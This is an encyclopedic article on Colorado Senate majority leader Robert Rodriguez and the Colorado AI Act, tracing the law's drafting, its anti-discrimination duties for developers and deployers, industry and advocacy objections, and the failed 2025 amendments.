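# Robert Rodriguez and the Colorado AI Act

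## Robert Rodriguez's route to the 2024 AI law

Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat from Denver, is the majority leader of the Colorado Senate and was the Senate prime sponsor of SB 24-205, the 2024 statute often called the Colorado AI Act. It was the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. The legislature delayed the law. In May 2026 it voted to repeal the law before it took effect, as Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reported. Rodriguez also sponsored the narrower law that replaced it, which companies must comply with from January 1, 2027.

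Rodriguez came to politics from the insurance business, where he started in a file room and became a senior analyst, according to Ballotpedia's *Robert Rodriguez (Colorado)*. Before his election he was also vice chair of the Denver Democratic Party and a manager at Independence House, an organisation that helps offenders re-enter society. Voters in Senate District 32 elected him in 2018 and again in 2022, the second time with 76 percent of the vote. He chaired the Senate's Business, Labor and Technology Committee, as Mayer Brown's *A Conversation With Senator Rodriguez About Colorado's Landmark AI Law* (2024) notes, and his fellow Democrats made him majority leader on September 8, 2023. The majority leader assigns committee seats and manages the daily calendar, The Colorado Sun reported at the time. Those powers probably helped him when he introduced a complicated bill four weeks before adjournment.

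### What the law was about

Under the 2024 law, a consequential decision is one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, work, credit, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A developer builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer uses it to make such decisions. For example, a company that sells résumé-screening software is a developer, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when using the system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. The privacy-law blog Byte Back set out these definitions when the bill passed.

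One of Rodriguez's examples was iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2023), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, accused the company of programming its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the agency, the software rejected more than 200 applicants. HR Dive reported that one of them was rejected instantly, reapplied about a day later changing only the birth date to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000.

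Federal law already forbade the conduct in the case, and the commission won its settlement without an AI statute. Opponents would make roughly this argument against Rodriguez's bill. But the evidence came from an applicant who happened to test the system with a second birth date. Rodriguez wanted companies to look for such problems themselves and to tell people when software was helping to make decisions about them.

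### The Colorado Privacy Act

He had already tried much of this approach in regulating personal data. In 2021, Rodriguez and Paul Lundeen, a Republican senator from Monument, sponsored SB 21-190, the Colorado Privacy Act, which made Colorado the third state with a comprehensive consumer privacy law. Rodriguez liked to explain the need for it with a story about a COVID-19 test. To see his result, he had to answer identity questions about cars he had once owned and the county of a rental property. He told The Colorado Sun that spring that he remembered thinking, "Why do you have this?"

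The two sponsors worked on the privacy bill for more than a year, and more than 230 lobbyists tracked it. Rodriguez said at a March 2024 panel, summarised by Byte Back, that he had found California's privacy law too complicated and Nevada's too lenient, and had worked from a Washington state draft instead. Amendments exempted airlines and narrowed the rights to opt out. Consumer advocates were angriest that individuals could not sue and that only the attorney general or a district attorney could enforce the act. Rodriguez answered that a European-style law, which would make companies ask for consent first, would be "a humongous lift" that he doubted the legislature would pass. The compromises brought him a near-unanimous result. The Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Personal Data Privacy* (2021) records votes of 35-0 in the Senate and 57-7 in the House.

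The act includes a limited right to opt out of automated profiling. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Consumer personal data rights* lets people refuse profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's finances, health, reliability or behaviour. The decisions covered concern lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care and essential goods or services, nearly the same list as the consequential decisions in the AI bill three years later. However, the definition of "consumer" in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-190* (2021) excludes job applicants and anyone acting in an employment context, so the applicants whom iTutorGroup rejected could not have used this right.

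The AI bill closed that gap. Like the Privacy Act, it relied on the attorney general for enforcement and barred private suits. Its impact assessments carried over the written risk reviews that the Privacy Act already required of companies that profile people.

### Maroney and the multistate group

Rodriguez also gained his closest ally through the Privacy Act. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had been trying for a couple of years to pass his own privacy bill and contacted Rodriguez to ask how Colorado had done it. Rodriguez told this story in January 2026 on *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026; machine-made transcript), an episode of a law firm's Regulatory Oversight Podcast. Maroney's bill passed a year later, other states followed, and the legislators involved kept comparing definitions and pitfalls. By 2022, as Rodriguez remembered it, they were talking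 about AI.

A formal group followed in September 2023, when more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting with Maroney in the lead, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that takes money from corporations and foundations, hosted the group. Experts briefed the members in some sessions, and the lawmakers talked among themselves in others. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states. Rodriguez sat on its steering committee alongside Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

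Maroney had heard "loud and clear" from technology companies that they disliked a patchwork of state laws. The group responded by agreeing on common terms before anyone legislated. He and Rodriguez went further, drafting a text together and circulating it to interested parties before their 2024 sessions opened. Maroney filed his bill, SB 2, in February, and Rodriguez filed his in April. Byte Back reported that Rodriguez's bill largely followed the Connecticut bill as it then stood, with some local additions, such as a power for the attorney general to write rules. Rodriguez said on the podcast that some of the definitions came from the European Union's AI Act.

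The group later lost its host over that European connection. On February 25, 2025, Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, announced that the Forum would withdraw. He wrote that critics of state AI laws had been making false claims about the Forum. He denied that it worked to import European-style regulation or used government grants for the group, and said he did not want misperceptions of the group to damage the Forum's non-partisan standing. That April, US Senator Ted Cruz said he was investigating whether federal grant money had gone into promoting state AI laws. In Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*, Maroney replied that the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support" and described the group as "on pause". The group later resumed, and by January 2026, Rodriguez said, it was meeting every two weeks with students and professors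 from Princeton as moderators.

The lawmakers had faced the opposite accusation a year earlier. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that articles in 2024 accused Maroney and a Texas colleague of peddling bills that industry had written. Maroney pointed out that a trade group, the Consumer Technology Association, was buying advertisements against his bill. Microsoft and IBM, however, supported him.

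### His case for acting

When Rodriguez presented SB 24-205 to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 24, 2024, he cited iTutorGroup and the health insurer UnitedHealth as examples of harm. UnitedHealth had alledgedly used an AI system with a 90 percent error rate to deny patients care, as Westword's *Colorado Legislators Advance Bill to Require Labels for AI-Generated Content* recounts. This example matches the bill less closely than iTutorGroup does. The bill's central duty, to guard against algorithmic discrimination, would not have covered a system that is wrong equally often about everyone, though the provisions on notice and appeal might have helped.

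His concerns extended beyond either case. At the March panel, he worried about job applications and about companies using AI as a shortcut. In committee, he spoke of information "that can be used to manipulate people and to harm people". He also thought that waiting would make AI harder to control. "Every year I think we delay, it gets more ingrained", he told reporters that April, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers target AI, social media and online data* (2024). He thought legislators had waited too long to act on social media, and he did not want to repeat the mistake.

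Rodriguez drew on his experience with privacy legislation to explain why a state should regulate AI when Congress could write one rule for the whole country. He said on the podcast that members of Congress had repeatedly proposed privacy bills but had always got stuck on whether to override state laws. He would welcome a federal law, preferably one that set a minimum on which states could build. He thought the complaint about a patchwork of state laws was overdone, because companies tend to adopt the strictest state's rule and apply it everywhere. He gave the example of cookie notices, which Coloradans saw on websites before Colorado had any such law.

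That point is fair for notices, since a company can show the same one in every state, but it is weaker where state requirements conflict. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who joined Rodriguez on the podcast and largely sympathised with him, said this had already happened with children's privacy, where complying with one state's law can mean departing from another's. Rodriguez's real safeguard against such conflicts was the text his bill shared with Connecticut's, and it depended on Connecticut passing its bill too.

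Rodriguez presented the bill as modest. He told the committee it was a "chassis", a set of assessments and disclosures to which later legislators could add specific rules for employers or lenders. In 2026 he said of the companies, "it's really asking them to try".

Early versions of the bill were broader. They also required developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to document their training and testing, and developers of image and video generators to mark their output as synthetic. They included criminal justice and essential goods in the list of consequential decisions. All of this was cut. "At the core of this bill is high-risk discrimination", Rodriguez told the Senate on May 3, conceding that the text was no longer everything he had wanted. Byte Back attributed the removal of the general-purpose section to a wish to narrow the bill's focus and address concerns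 from the negotiations and the hearing. Rodriguez later said he had tried not to stifle a new technology. He probably also had little choice, with two weeks left in the session. The narrower bill still covered the best-documented harms he had raised, but it left out most of his concerns about manipulation.

### Four weeks in the legislature

Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. At the Judiciary hearing two weeks later, he replaced the entire text to match changes in Connecticut. More than 100 people in Colorado's technology industry had signed a letter against the bill, and nearly every witness wanted the committee to amend or kill it. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Michael McReynolds of the governor's technology office both suggested a task force to study the subject instead.

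Rodriguez refused, arguing that the long rulemaking period before the law took effect would serve the purpose of a task force without delaying the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. If conflicts remained, "we have another year to come back and do tweaks", he said in The Colorado Sun (2024). The committee's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans. The legislature eventually passed the law and, through a separate bill, HB 24-1468, set up a task force to continue reviewing it.

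The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill 24-12 the same night, over the objections of Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, Connecticut Public reported in *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). Both bills still had to pass a second chamber before the two states' legislative sessions ended on May 8.

The Colorado Senate approved the bill 23-11 on May 3. Its House sponsors, Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, presented it to a committee the next evening. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists one witness in support. Labour representatives and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill for opposite reasons, and most other witnesses asked for amendments. The committee adopted two amendments and passed the bill 7-4.

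Apart from the cuts in scope, the main changes were to the definition of algorithmic discrimination and to enforcement. In the April 24 text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, algorithmic discrimination covered any system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. Under the final law, the use of the system has to result in such treatment or impact, which is much harder to show. Legislators also dropped district attorneys as enforcers, a role they had under the Privacy Act, and left only the attorney general. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, criticized this in *Is this bill worth signing?* (2024). It also wrote that the final bill required no disclosure of training data. This overstates the loss, because developers still had to give deployers a summary of the types of data they had used.

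Maroney's Connecticut bill failed on May 7, while the Colorado House was debating Rodriguez's, after Lamont said he would veto it. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes Lamont as saying, "I'm not convinced you want Connecticut to be the first one to do it". He also worried that AI startups would go to Georgia or Texas. The veto threat left Rodriguez without the second state his plan for uniform laws relied on. He went on alone, though the Polis administration was among those still asking for a task force, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

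The House passed the bill 41-22 on May 8, the last day of the session, with about half a dozen Democrats voting against it. The Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the bill again, 28-7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill received five more yes votes than it had in the Senate on May 3. One Democrat and six Republicans voted no.

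Looking back in 2026, Rodriguez thought he had negotiated thoroughly with the technology industry but had probably not done enough work with small startups. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, and put his reservations in writing. Rodriguez said the signature had surprised him and that he still could not tell "whether that was a gift or a curse".

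## What the 2024 law required and the objections to it

The 2024 law required companies to check certain AI systems for discrimination, keep records of the checks, and tell people when such a system had helped decide against them. These requirements were to take effect on February 1, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the legislature postponed them to June 30 and then replaced the law weeks before that date.

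In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman in Denver applies for a job at a hotel company with 300 employees. The company screens applicants with software bought from another firm. The software gives her a low score, and a recruiter relies on the score and rejects her. Under the law, the software firm is the developer, the hotel company is the deployer, and the woman is a "consumer", which meant any Colorado resident, including a job applicant.

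### Which systems counted as high-risk

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Without the "substantial factor" test, an employer could have avoided the law by having a person approve whatever the software recommended. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that helped make the decision and could change the outcome. The definition expressly included any prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision. A job applicant's AI-generated score could therefore count even if a recruiter made the final decision.

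Companies could not easily tell which systems this test covered. A score that a recruiter barely glances at is still "capable of altering the outcome". In the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024), the attorney general's staff asked the public whether the definition was clear enough. Some critics wanted the law to cover only systems that were a "controlling factor".

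A coalition of 13 labour, consumer and civil-rights groups replied in a slide presentation, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, that this change would gut the law. Applicants usually cannot see how an employer uses software. If a company may decide for itself that its software plays only a minor part, it discloses nothing, and nobody knows there is anything to challenge. The coalition pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which covers only tools that replace or dominate human judgement. Researchers had found that employers almost entirely ignored it. The coalition acknowledged that New York's enforcement was also weak, so the narrow definition may not be the only cause. The presentation makes a good case for a broad test, but it does not make the test clearer to a company that wants to comply.

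Supporters of the law also worried about its exclusion for systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task," a phrase it did not define. When Polis signed the bill, Consumer Reports warned that companies might describe résumé screening this way. The wording gives some support to that fear, because spreadsheets, calculators and other everyday software lost their exclusion if they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but the exclusion for procedural tasks had no such condition.

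### What the software maker had to do

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company took the specific steps listed in the law and followed any further rules from the attorney general, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption by proving that the company had not used reasonable care.

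The software maker in the example first had to give the hotel company documentation describing the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, its limitations, and in broad terms the types of data used to train it. The documentation also had to explain how the maker had tested the system for performance and discrimination, and how people should use and monitor it. As far as feasible, the maker had to supply whatever the hotel company needed for its own impact assessment.

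The developer also had to publish a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, listing the types of high-risk systems it offered and summarising how it managed the risk of discrimination. Finally, it had to warn the attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days if its testing showed that a system had caused discrimination or probably had, or if it received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer.

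The technology trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) objected in a letter asking Polis to veto the bill that disclosure could expose important business information. The final law let companies withhold trade secrets and exempted records they gave the attorney general from public-records requests. The coalition thought even this was too generous. An earlier version had let companies withhold anything "confidential or proprietary", and the groups had settled for an exemption that covered only trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they used it.

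### What the employer had to do

Before screening anyone, the hotel company would have needed a risk management programme that set out who would look for discrimination, how they would look for it, and how they would reduce it. The programme would have had to be reasonable given the company's size, the sensitivity of the data and a recognised risk framework.

The company also had to complete an impact assessment covering:

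- the system's purpose, benefits and intended uses
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about it
- the kinds of data that went in and the outputs that came out
- the measures used to judge performance, and the system's known limitations
- what the company told consumers, and how it monitored the system in use

The company had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it last used the system. In a separate annual review, it had to check that the system was not causing discrimination. It also had to publish a summary on its website. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

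The coalition wanted the assessments to also test a system's validity, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to. Such a test would have helped with the problem in Rodriguez's UnitedHealth example, because the law required employers to record how well their software performed but set no minimum standard.

### What the applicant could find out and demand

Before deciding, the hotel company had to tell the applicant that an AI system would be a substantial factor in the decision. It also had to give her a plain-language description of the system, the system's purpose, the nature of the decision and contact information. After rejecting her, it had to tell her the main reasons, including how and to what degree the system had contributed, what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from.

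She could then correct any wrong personal data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. If the software had misread the dates on her résumé and recorded a six-year gap in employment, she could have had the dates corrected and asked a person to look again. The law did not set a deadline for the review or say what the reviewer had to consider, and a company could refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", for example where delay might endanger someone's life. The coalition asked why the company should decide what was in the consumer's best interest.

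These rights would have helped her less if the software had marked down older applicants in general. Her explanation might have mentioned her graduation year, but it would not have shown her how other people over 50 had fared. She had no right to see the employer's impact assessment. According to the Colorado General Assembly's amendment, the April 24 version of the bill would have given her the assessment's results before a decision, along with the traits the software measured and the logic it used. But that version did not require reasons for a rejection or a chance to correct data, both of which the final law included.

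The coalition wanted both, along with explanations that people could act on, as in Minnesota's privacy law, which entitles people to learn what they might have done to get a different result. The groups said their proposed notice contained only information that software vendors already gave prospective customers. If so, the extra cost would have been small, though a description written for a hotel's purchasing department would need rewriting for a job applicant.

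### The defence for companies that fixed their mistakes

A company that had broken the law could still defeat a suit by the attorney general if it proved two things. It had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or user feedback it had encouraged, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

The law named two frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide that groups the work under four headings: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out whom a system might affect), measure (test for those risks) and manage (decide which risks to deal with first). ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for running an AI management system. It requires policies, objectives,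 risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

The law listed NIST "or" ISO/IEC 42001 for the employer's risk programme but joined them with "and" for the defence, a difference lawyers might have fought over. A company that followed only the NIST framework could not safely rely on the defence unless the attorney general designated that framework separately or a court was lenient. Companies could also use another recognised framework at least as strict as the law.

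Following either framework does not prove that a system is fair. Both mainly concern how an organisation manages risk, and they let it choose a measure of fairness and how much difference between groups is acceptable. The choice matters because some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, as *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains. If 50 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones are qualified, software that picked out exactly those people would be perfectly accurate for both groups, but it would pass 50 percent of the younger applicants and 30 percent of the older ones. Equalising the pass rates would mean rejecting qualified younger people or accepting unqualified older ones. A company can exploit such conflicts by reporting whichever measure makes its system look fair, which Meding calls "fairness hacking".

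Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but welcomed the defence in its testimony. The coalition thought the defence let companies off too easily, and wanted to limit it to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered. That last condition seems to conflict with the purpose of the defence, because a company that tests its software creates evidence against itself and so needs some incentive to test.

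### Small firms, insurers and banks

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website summary if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and let consumers see any suitable impact assessment the developer had given them. An applicant to a 20-person firm might therefore have seen more than an applicant to the hotel company could demand. These small deployers still had to give applicants notice, reasons, and a chance to correct their data and appeal.

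The coalition said the exemption's 50-employee threshold was far higher than those in other civil-rights and labour laws. It also argued that a small firm should lose the exemption if it used AI on large numbers of people. A ten-person tenant-screening business, for example, could affect thousands of renters.

The law treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' use of data and algorithms. This probably would have exempted UnitedHealth, one of Rodriguez's examples, from the AI law's detailed duties. The law also treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict as its own and required regular audits for discrimination. Other exemptions covered systems that federal agencies had approved and some health-care recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them.

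### Cost and preparation

On May 24, 2024, a week after Polis signed the law, 16 organisations wrote to him that it created "unacceptable risk" for businesses thinking of coming to Colorado. AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) lists signatories from finance, advertising, hospitals and technology, and a local AI interest group. They complained that the legislature had rushed the bill and that Colorado businesses often had to follow Connecticut's amendments to guess what would come next. Because Connecticut's bill had failed, they feared that Colorado would be an outlier.

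In response, supporters cited the small-business exemption. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* (2025) points out that developers also had to give their customers the information they needed to comply, and that companies had nearly two years to prepare. The law also saved companies work by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by accepting an assessment done for another law if it was reasonably similar.

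The 50-employee exemption addressed the concerns of restaurants and small landlords better than those of startups, because it applied only to deployers. A five-person company selling hiring software owed the same documentation, public statement and warnings as a large one. The industry's point about startups was therefore sound, although the letter did not estimate what compliance would cost.

Some large companies already did part of what the law required. Chamber of Progress told Polis that technology companies were increasingly investing in teams to detect bias, and cited Google's guidelines for checking training data and evaluating models. The group offered this as a reason not to legislate, but these efforts also suggest that big firms could meet the law's basic demands. It is less clear how well other companies were prepared. In September 2024 the Colorado Department of Law was still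 asking businesses which assessments they did, how often they tested software they had bought, and what different safeguards cost.

### The attorney general's powers

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice, with a civil penalty of up to $20,000, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The attorney general could also demand a developer's documentation or a deployer's risk policy and impact assessments, and the company had 90 days to hand them over.

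The office could also write rules on nearly every duty, and on the presumption and the defence. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Catapults AG Weiser to National Policy Influence* (2024) observed that "a lot comes down to" Attorney General Phil Weiser, a Democrat. The industry letter described this power as another source of uncertainty. The coalition wanted to keep it, since rules could clear up vague terms. Both had a point, because rules could add clarity but companies could not know how much until Weiser acted. In a September 2024 speech published by the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2024), he said that protecting consumers and encouraging innovation "can and should go hand-in-hand". His office collected comments until December 30.

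The rejected applicant could complain to Weiser's office, but she could not sue under the AI law. The coalition considered this limit one of the law's worst faults. It argued that states had badly under-enforced their privacy laws, and it wanted both consumers and local district attorneys to be able to sue. The compromise was awkward for supporters. In a 2025 leaflet, Consumer Reports listed the attorney general's sole authority among the features that spared businesses trouble, but it also asked legislators to allow private suits or give the attorney general more resources.

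However, she kept any claim she had under existing discrimination law. The AI law expressly preserved other rights, and neither the presumption nor the defence applied to such claims. The law could have given her evidence, since she would at least know from the notice and statement of reasons that software had scored her.

### Existing law and unintended discrimination

Many opponents thought existing law was enough. The industry letter said that employment and anti-discrimination laws already protected Coloradans, whatever technology a company used. In its testimony, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that a law about AI alone ignored offline discrimination, and that Colorado should strengthen its civil-rights laws instead. Kouri Marshall, who lobbied for the group, later asked for a delay and for sector-specific rules where existing law had gaps.

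The reply is that a ban on discrimination helps only people who have reason to suspect it, as the iTutorGroup applicant did. The AI law's notices and assessments addressed that problem, and stronger civil-rights laws would have done so only if they included similar duties.

A harder dispute was over whether companies should be responsible for results they did not intend. The law covered unlawful differential "treatment or impact", and impact means that a rule which looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. For example, the hotel's software might favour recent graduates and so disadvantage older applicants, even if nobody intended that. Critics, including Polis, objected to holding companies responsible for such results. Developers would find this especially difficult, since they may not know who will apply to each of their customers.

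The coalition answered in its slides that the Supreme Court had ruled 50 years earlier that discrimination does not require intent. That is true of employment claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but claims under the Constitution's equal protection clause do require intent. A better reply is that the AI law applied only to "unlawful" differences between groups. It relied on other laws to decide which differences were unlawful, and those laws often let an employer justify a requirement that the job really needs. Still, companies would have had to look for unintended effects in advance, without always knowing which ones a court would excuse.

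Groups on the other side thought the law was too weak. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) published a letter that December in which 13 organisations asked Colorado to ban the sale and use of discriminatory systems outright. EPIC's *Advocacy Groups Call on Colorado Lawmakers to Strengthen the State’s AI Act* (2024) contrasts this with the law's duty of care. Ordinary discrimination law does not excuse an employer for having been careful, and the groups feared that a weaker standard for software would suggest that discrimination by software mattered less. The clause preserving other claims met the legal part of that concern, but it could not prevent any such impression.

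### Europe, Virginia and Texas

Like the European Union's AI Act, Rodriguez's law defined a category of high-risk systems and divided duties between those who make AI and those who use it, as Fox Rothschild's *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes. The European law is much broader. It prohibits some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and its high-risk category includes law enforcement as well as recruitment and credit scoring. It also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, according to Meding, whereas Colorado's central duty concerned only discrimination.

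Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a similar structure in 2025. It was narrower and covered only systems specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March.

Texas began with a broader test than Colorado's. A bill by Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, counted AI as a "contributing factor" if its output was meant to be one consideration among others. The coalition warned that it would propose this wording if Colorado reopened its own definition. The multistate group of lawmakers asked EPIC for its views on the Texas and Connecticut bills, and EPIC (2025) urged the group to use broad definitions and allow private lawsuits.

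By contrast, the law Texas passed in June 2025 forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If the hotel company and its applicant were in Texas, the state would have to show that someone meant the software to screen out older people.

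## The governor's doubts and the failed amendments, May 2024 to August 2025

Business groups urged Governor Polis to veto the 2024 law. On May 7, the day before the final vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to him that nobody had first identified the gaps in existing law. On May 16, the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told him the lawmaking had been "rushed", according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Polis, who had been a dot-com entrepreneur before entering politics, shared much of their concern but signed the bill on May 17.

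In his signing statement, Polis accepted the bill's aim of preventing discrimination and welcomed the 21 months before it took effect. He objected mainly to its "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, The Sum & Substance reported. He asked companies and other interested parties to use the time to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

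Polis also asked legislators to reconsider the law's coverage of unintended discrimination, writing that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. He wanted Congress to pass a law that would override Colorado's, whereas Rodriguez preferred a federal minimum.

### The June 2024 letter

On June 13, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They said they would:

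- narrow the definition of AI to the systems with the highest risk
- regulate developers rather than smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy
- replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact
- treat the consumer's right to appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general

They were also open to delaying the law so that it would match other states' rules.

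Rodriguez conceded the most. Taken literally, the last two changes would have denied the rejected hotel applicant both advance notice and the chance of a human review. Weiser had also changed his position. That spring, his office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Polis, whose administration had wanted a task force instead of a law, now committed to some form of state regulation. But the letter was not binding, and Rodriguez's next bill left out much of what he had promised.

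### The task force

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force held six meetings between August 2024 and January 2025, with Rodriguez as chair and Representative Titone as vice chair. Its 26 members included the heads of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Technology Association, a policy analyst from Consumer Reports, and a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation. Google, Amazon, IBM, the American Civil Liberties Union and several startups gave presentations.

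The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputed provisions by how close the members were to agreement:

| Prospect of agreement | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | A handful of minor changes, without examples |
| Achievable with more time | Which decisions are consequential; exemptions; developers' documentation; timing of impact assessments |
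| Possible as part of a wider bargain | Definition of algorithmic discrimination; reports to the attorney general; deployers' risk programmes |
| Firm disagreement | "Substantial factor"; duty of care; small-business exemption; right to cure; trade secrets; appeals; the attorney general's rulemaking |

The last row contains most of the provisions that determined how strict the law would be. According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing*, members had formed an industry bloc and a public-interest bloc, which were still deeply divided at the final meeting.

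### What Rodriguez offered in SB 25-318

Rodriguez introduced *Senate Bill 25-318* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) to amend the act on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have repealed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers but kept assessments and disclosures. It would also have ended the duty to warn the attorney general about discrimination risks and tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination laws.

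Several exemptions were for small companies. A startup selling AI systems could have skipped some disclosures if it had raised less than $10 million from investors, had annual revenue below $5 million, had been earning revenue for less than five years, and its systems made fewer than a set number of decisions. The size limit for the small-deployer exemption would have risen from 50 workers to 100, and larger firms would have had extra time depending on their size, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Developers who released a model's weights (its numerical parameters) for anyone to use would generally have had no developer duties. Most requirements would have started in January 2027.

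Rodriguez also narrowed the right to appeal. It would no longer have covered decisions with a deadline set in advance, or "competitive" decisions, where choosing one person means rejecting another. The hotel applicant would have lost her right to appeal once the hotel had filled the job.

Other parts of the bill would have required deployers' impact assessments to also cover accessibility and possible violations of labour, privacy and consumer law, and would have given people more information about decisions. These changes gave some support to the business groups' complaint that the bill increased their burdens in places.

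### Why he killed his own bill

TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the law to exempt decisions that a human reviewed. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported that TechNet's regional director, Ruthie Barko, also objected that the bill gave companies only seven days to fix a violation. Seth Sternberg, a task force member and the chief executive of the technology firm Honor, called the bill a "poorly executed patch".

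The Colorado Bankers Association feared that banks would have to notify customers whenever anti-fraud software blocked a card payment. This worry was reasonable because the text exempted anti-fraud tools only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and it added banking transactions to the list of such decisions.

Weiser (2025) also opposed the bill. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, he called it "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay. He thought deployers might have to disclose their use of AI but should not have to do impact assessments, which he considered the developers' job. He added that policing so many deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office. His position was close to that of the June letter, which Rodriguez had also signed.

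Union lobbyist Kjersten Forseth told the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee on May 5 that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted". The percentage is rhetorical, but giving up the duty of care was a large concession. The industry's remaining demands, about which systems the law covered and what deployers had to do, affected far more companies.

Rodriguez told the committee he had realised a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching a consensus. He brought an amendment to the hearing that would replace the whole text with a short delay, to April 14, 2026. The Colorado Technology Association still wanted a delay to the end of that year. Rodriguez asked its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, whether his bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill.

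Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records that members first rejected, 4-3, a Republican amendment to delay the law until January 2027, then killed the bill 5-2. "Both sides were not happy with the bill", Rodriguez said. The vote left the February 2026 deadline in place, which kept pressure on the industry to negotiate.

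### The last two days of the 2025 session

That afternoon Polis sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed. All six were Democrats, and Bennet and Weiser were competing to succeed Polis as governor.

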